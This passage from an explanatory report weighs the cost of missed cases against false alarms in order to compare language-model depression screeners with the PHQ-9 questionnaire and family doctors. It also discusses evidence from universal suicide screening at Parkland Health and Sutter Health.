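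*Understanding uncertainty in large language model predictions of early death* (2026) applies a related idea to hospital notes. The researchers asked GPT-4o for a one-word answer on whether a patient was at high risk of dying in hospital, then applied conformal prediction. This method uses labelled past cases to decide when a model's answer is too uncertain to rely on by itself, with an error-rate limit that the user sets in advance. It too needs enough past cases that resemble the new ones.

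Newer general-purpose models can give consistent answers and still miss most people in one group. *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet on 234 assessments of whether a person needed a guardian. When the researchers repeated the test after 30 days, the models gave the same answer 94% to 97% of the time. ChatGPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.91 for one legal category, but recall for another was only about 30% because the models usually assigned those people to the first category.

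## What a missed case costs, and which model that favours

If a clinic can adjust how readily a model flags people, the best setting depends on how many false alarms the clinic would accept to avoid one missed case. This number is called the cost ratio. On the Kent State interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini is the better screener for depression if the ratio is below about 4, and the fine-tuned RoBERTa is better from there to about 17. The standard depression questionnaire would probably do better than both over most of that range.

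### A rule for flagging

Let one false alarm cost 1 and one missed case cost r, the cost ratio. Then:

total cost = r × missed cases + false alarms

If r is 1, the total cost is the number of wrong answers. Anyone who picks the most accurate model therefore treats a missed case as no worse than a false alarm.

The ratio also determines whom to flag. Suppose a person has a probability q of being depressed. Flagging them is a mistake only if they are well, so it costs 1 − q on average. Leaving them unflagged is a mistake only if they are depressed, so it costs q × r on average. Flagging is cheaper when q × r is greater than 1 − q, which rearranges to:

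q > 1 / (1 + r)

If a missed case is as bad as a false alarm, the clinic should flag anyone whose probability of being a case is above 50%. If a missed case is four times as bad, the threshold is 20%, and if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, infer the relative harm from the threshold. In their example, a doctor who orders a prostate biopsy whenever the risk of aggressive cancer exceeds 10% is treating a missed cancer as nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy.

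The rule also applies to groups. GPT-4.1 Mini flagged 40 people, and 23 of them (57.5%) were depressed. Following up its flags is better than flagging nobody if 57.5% is above 1 / (1 + r), which is true when the ratio r is above 0.74.

### Break-even points for the interview models

To make the models comparable, the table applies each one's error rates to a group of 555 people, of whom 81 are depressed and 474 are not. RoBERTa (at LoRA rank 32) missed 3 of 14 depressed people and wrongly flagged 33 of 86 others, which scales to 17.4 missed cases and 181.9 false alarms. The lowest-cost option for each ratio is in bold.

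| | Missed | False alarms | Cost, r = 0.5 | Cost, r = 2 | Cost, r = 10 | Cost, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 81 | 0 | **40.5** | 162 | 810 | 1,620 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini, prompted | 58 | 17 | 46 | **133** | 597 | 1,177 |
| RoBERTa with LoRA | 17.4 | 181.9 | 191 | 217 | **355** | 529 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 5.1 | 424.9 | 427 | 435 | 476 | 526 |
| Refer everyone | 0 | 474 | 474 | 474 | 474 | **474** |

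Two options break even at the ratio that makes their costs equal. For GPT-4.1 Mini and RoBERTa:

58r + 17 = 17.4r + 181.9, so r = 164.9 / 40.6 ≈ 4.1

For RoBERTa and referring everyone:

17.4r + 181.9 = 474, so r = 292.1 / 17.4 ≈ 16.8

Flagging nobody is therefore cheapest below 0.7, GPT-4.1 Mini from 0.7 to 4.1, RoBERTa from 4.1 to 16.8, and referring everyone above that.

LLaMA-3-8B is never the lowest-cost option, despite its 94% recall. It costs less than RoBERTa only when the ratio is above 19.8, and less than referring everyone only when the ratio is below 9.7. A clinic that gives missed cases enough weight to prefer LLaMA to RoBERTa would therefore do better to refer everyone without using a model.

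The ratios are easier to judge as clinicians' time. If an assessment takes half an hour, replacing GPT-4.1 Mini with RoBERTa adds about two hours of unnecessary assessments for each additional depressed person found. Assessing everyone instead of using RoBERTa adds more than eight hours for each additional person found. This assumes that the clinic has enough clinician time. RoBERTa flags about 245 of the 555 people, and a clinic with room for 100 assessments can't follow up that many, whatever the ratio.

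### How firm the break-even points are

RoBERTa's range depends on 14 depressed people. The next table shows how the range would differ if RoBERTa had found two fewer or two more of them, with the same number of false alarms.

| Depressed people found (of 14) | RoBERTa becomes cheaper than GPT-4.1 Mini at | Referring everyone becomes cheaper than RoBERTa at |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5.7 | 10 |
| 11 (actual result) | 4.1 | 17 |
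| 13 | 3.2 | 50 |

The lower limit changes only a little, but the upper limit changes a lot. RoBERTa would never be the best choice if its true recall were 52%, the bottom of its 95% interval. The version trained at rank 16 would not be either, because it missed about the same share of cases as GPT-4.1 Mini and raised four times as many false alarms.

According to Vickers and colleagues, someone who has to choose now should generally take the option with the best expected result, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. Confidence intervals are more useful for deciding whether to do more research first. More research would be well worth doing here.

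Prevalence matters as well. For any two screeners:

break-even ratio = (difference in false-alarm rate / difference in recall) × (1 − p) / p

At the Kent State prevalence of 14.6%, the last term is 5.9. At 5%, it is 19, so every break-even point more than triples. The comparison would then favour GPT-4.1 Mini at ratios from 2.4 to 13 and RoBERTa at ratios from 13 to 55. A clinic with a ratio of 10 would choose RoBERTa for a group like the Kent State participants but GPT-4.1 Mini for a group in which 5% of people were depressed, even if both models performed as before.

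The break-even points also apply only to the models as the researchers ran them. GPT-4.1 Mini might do about as well as RoBERTa at high ratios if it flagged people more readily. The newer GPT-5 Mini's accuracy of 0.85 means about 83 mistakes, which is enough to calculate its total cost at a ratio of 1 but not to rank it at any other.

### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers usually do this calculation in a slightly different form, called net benefit. It counts the cases found and subtracts a penalty for false alarms:

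net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

Here n is the number of people screened, and t is the threshold probability from the flagging rule. Since t = 1 / (1 + r), the last term equals 1/r, so each false alarm offsets 1/r of a found case. For a given group and ratio, the option with the highest net benefit always has the lowest total cost.

This table gives the net benefit per 100 people:

| | t = 50% (r = 1) | t = 20% (r = 4) | t = 10% (r = 9) | t = 5% (r = 19) |
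|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | 4.0 |
| RoBERTa | −21.3 | 3.3 | 7.8 | 9.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | −62.9 | −5.5 | 5.2 | 9.7 |
| Refer everyone | −70.8 | −6.8 | 5.1 | 10.1 |

At a threshold of 10%, using RoBERTa is worth as much as finding 7.8 depressed people per 100 with no false alarms. If the clinic currently assesses everyone, this benefit is equivalent to avoiding about 24 unnecessary assessments per 100 people without missing a case.

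A decision curve plots these numbers against the threshold, with one line for each option. Vickers and colleagues recommend a model if its line is the highest at every threshold that reasonable doctors and patients might choose. A yes-or-no screener can go on the same graph. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* treats a positive answer as a probability of 1 and a negative one as 0, so the same people stay flagged at every threshold.

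Van Calster and colleagues describe expected cost as an alternative to net benefit. It uses the threshold that gives the lowest expected cost for the chosen error costs, while net benefit uses the model's probabilities as they are. A model whose probabilities are all too low can therefore score well on expected cost but poorly on net benefit, and a clinic that relied on those probabilities would miss people.

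Kitchen and colleagues suggest another way to reflect the costs, a version of F1 called F-beta:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / [(1 + β²)TP + β² × FN + FP]

F2 (the F-score with β = 2) gives a misleading ranking here for a clinic that considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm, although the F2 denominator weights the two errors in that ratio. RoBERTa has an F2 of 0.56, LLaMA 0.46 and GPT-4.1 Mini 0.32. With missed cases given four times the weight of false alarms, their error totals are 251, 445 and 249. F2 ranks LLaMA well above GPT-4.1 Mini even though LLaMA's weighted total is nearly twice as high.

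### What the mistakes cost in practice

The best estimates of these costs are for suicide, where economists can put figures on both the outcome and the care. *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients* (Ross, Zuromski and colleagues, 2021) calculates how accurate a prediction must be to justify offering help to the patients it flags. The two kinds of help it considers are active contact and follow-up, which costs $96 per patient per year according to HealthDay, and cognitive behavioural therapy, which costs $1,088.

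Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024), in *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models*, report the precision needed at a specificity of 95%. The flagging rule converts each figure into the number of false alarms that one correct flag would justify:

| Predicted outcome | Contact and follow-up | Cognitive behavioural therapy |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide attempt | 0.8% (about 120 false alarms) | 1.7% (about 60) |
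| Death by suicide | 0.07% (about 1,400) | 0.2% (about 500) |

These ratios are far above those at which the ranking of the interview models reverses. They don't apply to depression, because a missed case of depression is usually much less serious than a suicide attempt. But they show that a screener can be worth using even if more than 99% of its flags are wrong, provided the response is cheap, harmless and at least somewhat effective.

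The best argument for favouring recall is that a false alarm ends when a clinician finds that the person is well, while a missed case may go untreated for months. Seyedsalehi and Fazel argue that low precision may not be a problem if being flagged does no harm and the help offered has other benefits, such as preventing accidental deaths. They also cite an economic model of OxMIS, a tool for people with severe mental illness, in which a 1% risk threshold saved money and slightly improved health. Fazel helped develop OxMIS, so he is not a neutral judge of it.

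Zhu and colleagues make a similar case for the interview models, treating recall as a primary measure. They suggest that even one positive flag could make people more aware of their condition and lead them to seek advice, and conclude that models with high recall may be useful early-warning tools even if their precision is lower. LLaMA's results show the limits of this argument, because a flag that goes to 90% of people, sick or well, gives them almost no information about their own condition.

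Favouring recall is harder to justify when a false alarm can lead to serious harm. An unneeded phone call does little harm, but an unnecessary antidepressant can have side effects, and a forced hospital stay can seriously damage a person's life and their trust in doctors. If a false alarm becomes ten times as harmful, the ratio of harm from a missed case to harm from a false alarm falls from, for example, 20 to 2. The best choice for the Kent State group then changes from using no model to using the very cautious GPT-4.1 Mini.

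False alarms can also cause missed cases. Kitchen and colleagues warn of alert fatigue, in which clinicians who see too many false alarms stop responding to alerts. RoBERTa correctly flags nearly three times as many depressed people as GPT-4.1 Mini, but only about a quarter of its flags are correct. If clinicians followed up a random selection of fewer than 36% of RoBERTa's flags, they would reach fewer depressed people than by following up every flag from GPT-4.1 Mini.

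Clinicians have used suicide risk ratings for decades, but the ratings predict suicide poorly. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* reports that up to 99.8% of patients rated high risk do not die by suicide in the near future, and that clinicians had rated nearly half of those who do die by suicide as low risk. Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise against using such ratings to predict suicide. A screener can likewise send many people for help they don't need while falsely reassuring others.

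Both sides could be right about different services. A crisis banner in a chatbot takes up a second or two of the user's time, so a company could reasonably accept hundreds of false alarms for each crisis it catches. Sending police to someone's home needs a much higher threshold. It therefore makes little sense to build a single ratio of false alarms to caught crises into a model that several services will use.

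The right ratio can also vary between patients. Seyedsalehi and Fazel give the example of a clinician who sets a higher threshold for referral or admission when a patient has strong support from family and friends. This is sensible because someone else may notice if the patient gets worse. But if a screener has already lowered its estimate because of that support, as GPT-4.1 Mini seems to do, the higher threshold counts it a second time. Having the screener estimate only the probability of illness, and leaving the clinic to weigh the consequences of errors, would avoid this.

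Lost trust is much harder to measure than the price of clinicians' time or therapy. Kitchen and colleagues say they have not yet worked out the balance of costs for their own suicide model. For depression, a clinic will probably have to choose a plausible range of cost ratios and check whether the same screener performs best across it.

### The questionnaire and the family doctor

A new screener also has to improve on what clinics already do. The PHQ-9 questionnaire takes a few minutes and needs no language model. *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* cites a pooled analysis in which the PHQ-9 again had 85% recall and 85% specificity. Those figures were measured mostly against the SCID, the interview the Kent State clinicians used.

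Family doctors working without a questionnaire do much worse. Zhu and colleagues cite an analysis of 41 studies with more than 50,000 patients, in which doctors identified 47.3% of people with depression. *A multimodal approach to depression diagnosis* gives the same figure and a specificity of 81.3%, and adds that doctors record the diagnosis in only 33.6% of cases.

Here is how these rates would work out in the same group of 555 people:

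| | Missed (of 81) | False alarms (of 474) | Cost, r = 2 | Cost, r = 10 | Cost, r = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | 12 | 71 | 95 | 193 | 314 |
| Family doctors | 43 | 89 | 174 | 516 | 942 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 58 | 17 | 133 | 597 | 1,177 |
| RoBERTa | 17 | 182 | 217 | 355 | 529 |

The PHQ-9 would have the lowest total cost if a missed case costs between 1.2 and 33 times as much as a false alarm. Its cost is lower than RoBERTa's at any ratio because it misses fewer people and raises fewer false alarms. Even if RoBERTa had found 13 of its 14 cases, its cost would be lower than the PHQ-9's only at ratios above 17.

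The models compare better with unaided doctors. GPT-4.1 Mini has a lower cost than the doctors at ratios below 4.7, and RoBERTa does at ratios above 3.7, so at least one of the models has a lower cost at every ratio. A language model would therefore be most useful where conversations are recorded but questionnaires aren't used.

These comparisons across populations are rough. The PHQ-9 consists of direct questions about symptoms, whereas the Kent State interviewers asked about people's lives, so the two methods used very different information. The Kent State participants had also been through stressful events, which could raise healthy people's questionnaire scores and cause more false alarms. In a fair test, the same people would complete the questionnaire, the recorded interview and the SCID.

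The PHQ-9's accuracy varies a lot. *Clinical association between current depressive symptoms and odds ratio product* puts its recall at 88% against semi-structured interviews, which leave room for clinical judgement, and at 67% to 75% against fully structured ones. In *The validity and reliability of the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 for screening depression*, a study of primary care patients in Botswana, the usual cutoff had a recall of 68.6% and a specificity of 79.6%. If the PHQ-9 had the same recall and specificity in the Kent State group, RoBERTa would be the best option for ratios from about 11 to 17.

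Doctors' detection rates vary even more. *Under detection of depression in primary care settings* reviewed 12 country-level reports from low- and middle-income countries. Clinicians detected no cases of depression in four of the reports and fewer than 12% of cases in another five. In clinics like these, the realistic alternative to using a model is flagging almost nobody, so even GPT-4.1 Mini's 28% recall would be an improvement if it held up in the local language.

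Doctors also have thresholds, and training can change them. *Interventions to improve the detection of depression in primary healthcare* describes a programme that included training in detection at two practices. In one, recall rose from 25% to 50% while specificity fell from 94% to 72%. In a group like the Kent State one, that would mean about five more false alarms for each additional case found. In the other practice, recall rose from 60% to 83% and specificity barely changed, from 62% to 60%, which would mean about one more false alarm for every two additional cases. The first result would be worthwhile only if a missed case were more than five times as harmful as a false alarm, while the second would be worthwhile at almost any ratio.

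Doctors also get further chances to spot a case, and their accuracy is higher when researchers measure it over 3 to 12 months rather than at a single visit. A case the model misses does less harm if the patient will see a doctor again next month than if the screening was their only contact with health care.

Current practice only loosely indicates the ratio of false alarms to additional cases found that health services accept. If 7.8% of adults are depressed, the PHQ-9 raises about two false alarms for each case it finds, so recommending it over no screening implies a ratio of at least 2. Giving every adult a diagnostic interview would add about 67 false alarms for each additional case found, and no health service does that, so the ratio is presumably below 67. Any of the interview models' break-even points above 2 would fall within that range.

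### When a flag leads to care

A depressed person who is flagged but gets no help is no better off than one the model missed, yet the total cost has so far been calculated as if every case found were a success. If only a share c of the found cases receives effective care, the benefit of finding a case falls from r to c × r, and the clinic should use c × r instead of r when choosing a screener.

For example, a clinic with a ratio of 10 would choose RoBERTa over GPT-4.1 Mini if every found case received good care. If only 30% did, its effective ratio would be 3 and it would choose GPT-4.1 Mini. A service with a long waiting list gains little from a more sensitive screener, and the extra false alarms would make the list longer.

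The largest recent test of screening comes from Parkland Health, a public hospital system in Dallas. In February 2015 it began asking all its patients about suicide, using a short set of standard questions rather than a language model. Kimberly Roaten, who leads the programme, discussed the reasons in an interview for Pew Charitable Trusts' *Universal Screening Can Help Identify People at Risk for Suicide* (2022). People who die by suicide are more likely to have seen a family doctor or emergency department than a psychiatric clinician, so screening only psychiatric patients would miss many of them. MDedge cites data in which half of those who died had seen a clinician in the previous month without anyone detecting a higher risk.

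Psychiatric News' *Universal Suicide Screening Uncovers Many Hidden At-Risk Patients* (2026) summarises the results, which Childs and colleagues published in October 2026. They compared the five years before and after the change, covering 5.2 million visits and hospital stays:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identified, all encounters | 0.7% | 3.5% |
| Risk identified, outpatient encounters | 0.04% | 1.6% |

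The relative increases were largest among older adults, Black patients, people who were divorced, separated or widowed, and people who paid for their own care or relied on charity. Among Spanish-speaking patients, staff still identified risk in fewer than 1% of encounters, possibly because of language or cultural barriers.

The results show that a busy hospital system with limited money can screen everyone, and that doing so flags many more people. They don't show how many of those people were at risk. A fivefold increase in flags could come from finding hidden cases, raising more false alarms, or both, and there was no reference label to separate the two. Some of the increase may also come from repeat visits and from the 2018 closure of a nearby psychiatric facility, which sent more psychiatric patients to Parkland.

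The summary gives no figures for treatment, suicide attempts or deaths, so the results don't show whether the additional flags helped anyone. Childs and colleagues say that careful study is still needed of the cost of following up patients who screen positive but are in no immediate danger. Parkland completes 40,000 to 50,000 screenings a month, according to MDedge. If 3.5% were positive, staff would have about 1,400 to 1,750 people to follow up each month. Roaten told MDedge that the cost and workload had been minimal because the system reserves its most valuable resources for the patients at highest risk.

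Evidence from Sutter Health, in northern California, comes closer to showing a benefit. The health system adopted a standard suicide questionnaire for all patients aged 10 and over and helped those at risk get mental health care. PsychiatryOnline's *Switch to Columbia Screener Improves Hospital System’s ID of Suicide Risk* reports that more at-risk patients then received psychiatric follow-up. This is a good sign, but it doesn't show that there were fewer suicide attempts.

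To measure that, researchers would have to introduce a screener at some clinics and not others, ideally at random, and compare what happens to their patients. In 2024, Seyedsalehi and Fazel knew of no such study for any suicide prediction model.
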